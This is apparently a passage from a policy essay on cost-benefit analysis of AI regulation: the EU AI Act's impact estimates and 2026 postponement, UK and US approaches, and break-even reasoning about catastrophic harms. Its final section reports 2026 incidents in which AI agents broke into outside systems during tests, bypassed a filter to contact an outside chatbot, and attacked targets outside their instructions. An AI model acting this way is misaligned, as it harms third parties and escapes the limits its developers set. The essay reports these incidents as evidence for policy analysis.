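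These estimates did not include catastrophes. The Commission described dangers that were mostly accidents involving a single product, such as a scanner that misdiagnoses patients or a car that misreads a stop sign. The largest dangers involved software that runs critical utilities.

Legislators addressed larger dangers later, agreeing in December 2023 on duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots like ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* calls this a significant shift from the original proposal. *Recital 110* of the European Union's final Act lists risks that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. The 2021 estimate doesn't cover the costs or benefits of these duties.

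Even the costs that the Commission did estimate were disputed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the research institute whose figures the Center had used, replied that this was the cost of setting up and running a new quality management system, and that companies that already had one would pay much less. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, noted that the Commission had left out some categories of cost that its supporting study included.

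Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, doubted that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, because the law defined the category so broadly. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), he asked the Parliament's staff for a substitute assessment. If 30% of systems were high-risk, the Commission's method would put compliance costs at about €900 million a year. Voss could challenge the cost estimate because the Commission had published its assumptions, but nobody could do the same for the harms.

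### The postponement of 2026

The main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026 the EU moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards for how companies should comply were late.

In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), officials estimated that applying the duties without standards would raise the costs of compliance and verification by 34%. They took those costs from the 2021 assessment:

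34% × (€100 million to €500 million + €100 million) = €68 million to €204 million a year

The 34% came from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge to prepare for the Act. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected 50% to 80%, and about 27% expected 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Taking the middle of each band, and 80% for the top one, gives an average of 34% only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives 57%. The officials may therefore have understated the saving, although companies that wanted a delay had a reason to exaggerate their costs.

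The officials expected the changes to the AI Act to save €297 million to €433 million a year. At least half of this came from dropping a requirement that companies train their staff to understand AI. The officials assumed that this training cost 222,750 companies an average of €1,000 each.

They conceded that postponing the high-risk duties could delay the protection of people's rights, but they called this proportionate and gave no figure for it. They expected no change in the effect on safety because the requirements themselves would stay the same, but requirements that start 16 months late can't prevent accidents in the meantime.

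The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the lack of a full impact assessment and calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". The officials could have answered part of this criticism with their own numbers. With the 34% increase, the duties would have cost €268 million to €804 million a year. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if the duties would have prevented less harm than that in that time, and the officials could have asked experts whether this was likely.

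### Britain, the American states and the White House

British officials also emphasized economic growth. The government's *UK AI Regulation Impact Assessment* proposes to judge success partly by investment in small AI companies, the share of the public who feel positive about AI and Britain's position in an international ranking. All three measures could improve even if AI injured more people.

American states usually estimate only how a bill would affect the state's own budget. In California, the legislature's appropriations committees estimate what a bill would cost the state government. For the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, those costs include staff to receive reports of dangerous incidents. New York's legislators publish a statement of a bill's fiscal implications, and Illinois legislators can request a note on a bill's effect on state spending and revenue.

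A fiscal analysis of this kind leaves out most of what matters in a cost-benefit analysis, including what developers would pay and the benefit to people the law would protect from a disaster. A law that saved thousands of lives could appear in it only as a small expense to the state.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The state's legislators didn't say how likely such an incident was or how much the law would reduce that likelihood. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

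A federal agency that wrote an expensive AI rule would have to prepare a regulatory impact analysis. The White House avoided that step in September 2026 by choosing a voluntary agreement, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Five days later, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

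In 2021, the European Commission considered a voluntary label for trustworthy AI. It reasoned that the label would have no net cost, because companies would apply only if they expected to gain. But it concluded that the label would protect people no better than doing nothing, since the makers of risky systems could choose not to apply.

Its first point fits the White House accord well, but a company that compares its own costs and gains has little reason to count the losses a disaster would cause to strangers. The second point fits less well, because several leading developers did sign. The greater danger is that a company will stop complying when a promise becomes expensive.

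### One cost and harms of different sizes

Break-even analysis could have helped the Commission even though it thought the value of preventing harm was impossible to calculate. Including verification, it expected the high-risk duties to cost €200 million to €600 million a year. Dividing that cost by the loss from each harm shows how many harms the duties must prevent:

| Loss from each harm | To justify €200 million a year | To justify €600 million a year |
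|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 4,000 a year | 12,000 a year |
| €10 million | 20 a year | 60 a year |
| €1 billion | 1 every 5 years | 3 every 5 years |
| €100 billion | 1 every 500 years | 1 every 167 years |
| €10 trillion | 1 every 50,000 years | 1 every 17,000 years |

The first row might describe people who lose a year's pay because faulty software rejects their job applications. Officials could check whether the duties prevent 12,000 such cases a year by testing the software and surveying employers. They have no comparable way to check the last row, so they could not disprove a claim that the duties are a bargain because they prevent one €10 trillion disaster every 17,000 years.

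Analysts can still ask how the duties would prevent the disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the duties must remove 6% of that chance to justify their cost of €600 million a year. Better records for recruitment software would hardly affect whether someone uses a different AI system to design a virus.

The same method works for California's law. If the law costs developers $20 million a year, it would break even by preventing one $1 billion incident, about the smallest it covers, every 50 years.

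The number of harms the duties must prevent depends far more on which harm is chosen than on the disputed compliance costs. Tripling the costs triples that number, while moving from the first row to the last divides it by 200 million.

### Whether AI rules should have to pass a cost-benefit test

People who want a cost-benefit test for AI rules worry that fear will otherwise drive regulation. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, took this position in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020). He told agencies to weigh a rule's full costs and benefits and to compare AI systems with whatever they would replace. He warned them against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard.

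His comparison helps regulators avoid a real error. Suppose software for reading medical scans misses 20 tumours that doctors would have caught but finds 100 that they would have missed. As with the filter rule, many of the people who benefit will never know it, so a regulator who follows public concern might ban the software and leave 80 more tumours undetected.

Critics fear that a strict cost-benefit test would block action until somebody can measure the harm. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski warns that regulating AI as a set of risks tends to neglect injuries that are hard to quantify. A strict test would probably have blocked the limit on vinyl chloride, because nobody had yet measured the chemical's harm.

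A strict cost-benefit test of the AI Act could give an arbitrary result, because it would depend on which figures analysts include and not on whether the Act's high-risk duties protect anyone. Those duties cost up to €600 million a year. If analysts count harms without a figure as zero, the duties have no counted benefit and fail. If analysts include the €294.9 billion from the Commission's footnote, the duties pass easily.

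Governments could avoid most of this problem by requiring officials to publish a calculation without making the rule's adoption depend on the result. The calculation would still take time, and delay matters more for AI than for dikes. The Commission sent its first draft assessment to the Board in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the main high-risk duties will start in December 2027. The analysis caused only part of that delay, but a government that had to redo it for each new generation of AI might never finish.

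A requirement to weigh costs and benefits would also apply when a government weakens a rule. The Jacques Delors Centre wanted a fuller assessment because it feared that the EU was reducing protection without knowing the consequences. The lack of cost-benefit analysis made the postponement easier, though some critics expect such analysis to delay new rules.

In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2023), Sunstein accepts that officials sometimes can't assign probabilities to outcomes, and says this may be true of some problems that AI raises. He understands the appeal of eliminating the worst case, but sees serious problems with doing so if it would be very costly, give up large benefits or "miracles", or create new dangers that are just as uncertain.

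These conditions distinguish light precautions from burdensome ones. A large developer can publish a safety plan at little cost and without giving up a medical discovery, so a government could reasonably require one before anyone has measured the risk. Stopping development for ten years might raise all three of Sunstein's problems, so people who propose it need much better evidence about the danger and about how the pause would reduce it.

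### What the AI agent incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, officials had little experience of AI systems doing serious damage on their own. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

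Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot during training.

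These cases show that AI agents can get around the limits developers set for them, which some people had treated as speculation. They also give a rough idea of how often small failures happen. But the companies chose which cases to disclose, and nobody outside them knows how many tests ended without trouble.

The frequency of AI failures may also change with each new model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested in a simulated network whether models would attack targets outside their instructions. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards switched off, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A record of AI failures may be out of date within months, whereas Van Dantzig could use decades of tide records because the sea had changed slowly.

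Even a reliable count of small failures would leave the chance of a catastrophe very uncertain. Suppose that six incidents a year each do €1 million of damage, and that larger incidents are rarer by the same factor each time the damage grows tenfold:

| Each tenfold increase in damage is | Yearly chance of a €10 trillion disaster | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five times rarer | 1 in 13,000 | €768 million |
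| Twenty times rarer | 1 in 213 million | €47,000 |

The six small incidents fit both rows equally well, but preventing the disaster is worth about 16,000 times as much in the first row as in the second. Records of medium-sized incidents would help show which row is right. Over ten years, governments should expect about 12 incidents that do €10 million of damage if the first row is right, and about three if the second is. The pattern still might not hold for the largest disasters, which could require AI systems far more capable than any that caused the incidents on record.
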